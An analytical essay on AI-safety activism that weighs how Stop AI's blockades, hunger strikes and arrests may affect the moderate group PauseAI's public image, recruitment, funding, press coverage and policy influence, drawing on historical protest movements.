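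PauseAI says most people already agree that advanced AI development should be paused, but support for a pause does not show what people think of PauseAI. A fairly simple experiment could test whether a Stop AI blockade changes their opinion of the group. Researchers would describe PauseAI to all participants and the blockade to a random half. They would need about 800 people in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found. A blockade is milder than throwing stones at cars, so the effect might be smaller and require a larger sample. Researchers should also test a version in which a newspaper reports the blockade without mentioning that PauseAI opposes it.

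### Members and money

Stop AI is too small to have taken many supporters from PauseAI. About 20 people came to hear Kaufmyn after her sentencing, while da Rui and Fournes describe thousands of PauseAI supporters and volunteers in more than 15 countries. Losing an experienced organizer such as Reichstadter could matter more, just as CND may have missed a few committed activists more than several thousand marchers. But PauseAI had forbidden what he most wanted to do, so he might have left even if Stop AI didn't exist.

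Stop AI could also bring new people into the movement, as the Committee of 100 did. da Rui and Fournes cite research on the 1964 Freedom Summer campaign in Mississippi, which found that people who took part differed from those who dropped out mainly in having friends in the campaign and earlier organizing experience. If recruitment depends mostly on friends, hostility between Stop AI and PauseAI would make it harder for PauseAI to recruit people who discover the issue through a blockade and later want a legal way to help, because they would know few people who could introduce them to the group.

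Money is a bigger worry for PauseAI. Da Rui and Fournes say it had raised less than $600,000 in about three years and had enough money to last until October 2026. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run and had funding only until the end of June. Goldman names the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the open letter that inspired PauseAI's name, as its largest single funder.

According to one participant in the debate about PauseAI US, a major fund refused to support PauseAI because the fund had ruled out all advocacy and anything that resembled a call for violence, which it defined very broadly. One person's account is not enough to establish this.

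Even if the account is accurate, the alleged rule covered all advocacy, so the fund might have turned PauseAI down even if there had been no militants. The participant partly blamed PauseAI US for the funders' attitude, which would make that attitude a reaction to harsh language rather than to civil disobedience.

In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore says she spent a lot of time answering effective altruists' demanding questions in a fundraising contest. She says she ranked well but didn't get the prize money, though some donors gave separately after reading the discussion. She expects effective altruism to split into camps for and against the AI industry.

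Unlike the civil rights organizations Haines studied, a group that depends on a few large donors can gain or lose much of its income through one donor's decision. Donors who dislike PauseAI's association with militants could therefore seriously harm it by withholding money, but a donor who wanted a respectable alternative to Stop AI could also greatly increase PauseAI's income. There is no good evidence yet that any donor has done so.

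Moderate organizations have also lost staff over militant language. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that organized a well-known statement on extinction risk, hired the podcast host John Sherman as director of public engagement in 2025. The center soon parted ways with him after it emerged that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the danger.

### Press attention

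Kaufmyn told reporters that she wanted to "sound the alarm", and she was prepared to go to jail if it helped spread Stop AI's warnings, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. The blockade worked fairly well by that standard, since three people blocked doors in February 2025 and newspapers were still covering it eighteen months later because prosecutors had taken the case to trial.

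The coverage also gave well-known people a reason to comment. Holdo (2026), in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who thought it farcical that Kaufmyn went to jail while AI executives who admit their products could cause extinction did not. Russell hoped for this kind of story, in which the punishment draws attention to the argument. But Stop AI's other big stories were about Kirchner's disappearance and a lawyer's team serving Altman with a subpoena on stage, and readers learned little about AI from either.

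Callender seems to have seen publicity mainly as a way to pressure Anthropic. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes him saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go for more than 40 days. A company that has just sold shares to the public may care more about its image than a defence ministry does. But it may also decide that giving in to one hunger striker would encourage others.

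### Officials, companies and the people who work for them

Militants can help moderates win concessions only if officials have something to offer that the moderates would accept. AI activists are well placed to meet this condition. PauseAI wants a pause but says its supporters would also strengthen the case for other serious safety policies, so a politician could offer it measures well short of a treaty. Macmillan had no comparable compromise to offer CND.

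But militants help moderates only if officials also fear the militants, and there is little sign that they do. Police removed the protesters at OpenAI's San Francisco and Washington buildings, and a court ordered Kaufmyn to stay away. The San Francisco district attorney described her conviction as a message that protesters can't endanger public safety "as a means to an end". None of this suggests that officials needed moderates to help them restore order.

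At PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. Larger legal rallies would show that support directly. A blockade would help only if it persuaded more people to write to their representatives or join PauseAI.

A private company can act more quickly than a government, and Anthropic could have met at least one of Callender's conditions by itself. It could have issued the warning that "AI might kill everyone", a demand mentioned in TechSpot's headline. But if a company stopped building advanced AI, its rivals would continue, so its managers can honestly say that the protesters should be talking to governments. The Clamshell Alliance didn't have this difficulty, because no competitor could quickly replace a cancelled reactor at Seabrook.

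The companies also employ people who share many of the activists' fears. Holdo notes that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 over the company's lack of accountability and that other developers supported the decision. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes disagreement that month over calls for a coordinated slowdown. The resignation came weeks after Kaufmyn went to jail, but the timing alone doesn't show that protest contributed to it.

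Safety staff at AI companies could put pressure on their employers that no outsider can match. A company worried about blockades might listen to these employees more, which would be a positive radical flank effect for moderates inside the company. It might also start treating internal critics as allies of the blockaders. The British anti-nuclear movement never had a substantial moderate wing among people working on nuclear weapons.

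### Activists' arguments about a militant wing

da Rui and Fournes give a surprisingly favourable account of militants for leaders of a group that forbids law-breaking. They say radical activists "stretch the Overton window", meaning the range of policies that people consider reasonable to discuss. They borrow a scheme from the activist Bill Moyer, who thought successful movements need four roles:

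1. Citizens show that ordinary people accept the concern as normal.
2. Change agents organize those citizens into a political force.
3. Reformers work with officials and draft policy.
4. Rebels use opposition and defiance to force the issue onto the agenda.

PauseAI sees itself as a change agent, one of the activist roles in Moyer's scheme. It wants others to fill the remaining roles, including the rebel's, but refuses to ally with anyone whose tactics would undermine its long-term aims. CND's conference took a similar view in 1961, though PauseAI has been more careful to keep itself separate. Da Rui and Fournes admit that Moyer's scheme is a rule of thumb. The scheme also makes the rebel's contribution sound more certain than the evidence allows.

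Militants often argue that time is short. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* quotes Reichstadter's warning that the days left to end the race to superintelligence "are dwindling rapidly". If he is right, a strategy that needs six years to fill the streets of London could be too slow. But on a short deadline, a movement that alienates the public may not have time to recover.

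Another argument is about credibility. Pho's December article contrasts how urgently AI safety advocates talk with how reluctant they are to take drastic measures. Someone who hears that AI may soon kill everyone, and then sees 300 people holding signs, might reasonably wonder whether the protesters mean it. Going to jail is a convincing way to show sincerity, but it doesn't show that the belief is true, and many people have gone to prison for beliefs that most of the public found absurd.

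One contributor to *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, an online discussion, argued that AI activists copy the climate movement without anything like its scientific consensus, so blockading an AI company will only make them look like a "doomsayer caricature". This objection has become weaker as more prominent people have given similar warnings, though passers-by who haven't heard those warnings may still see only a caricature. PauseAI can now quote Sam Altman saying that a mistake with AI could mean "lights out for all of us", and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, putting the chance of extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent.

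Activists on both sides say organized protest prevents violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organizing matters more after the attack on Altman's home because it gives people "something other than violence to do". PauseAI makes a similar argument for legal protest, and warns that the alternative is desperate individuals acting alone. Weiss-Blatt believes the groups' rhetoric helps create those individuals.

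The suspect's history fits either view. He found both groups' forums, and both made clear they would not tolerate talk of violence, but prosecutors say he later attacked Altman's home. Others in his position may have joined a rally or a blockade instead, and nobody would hear about them.
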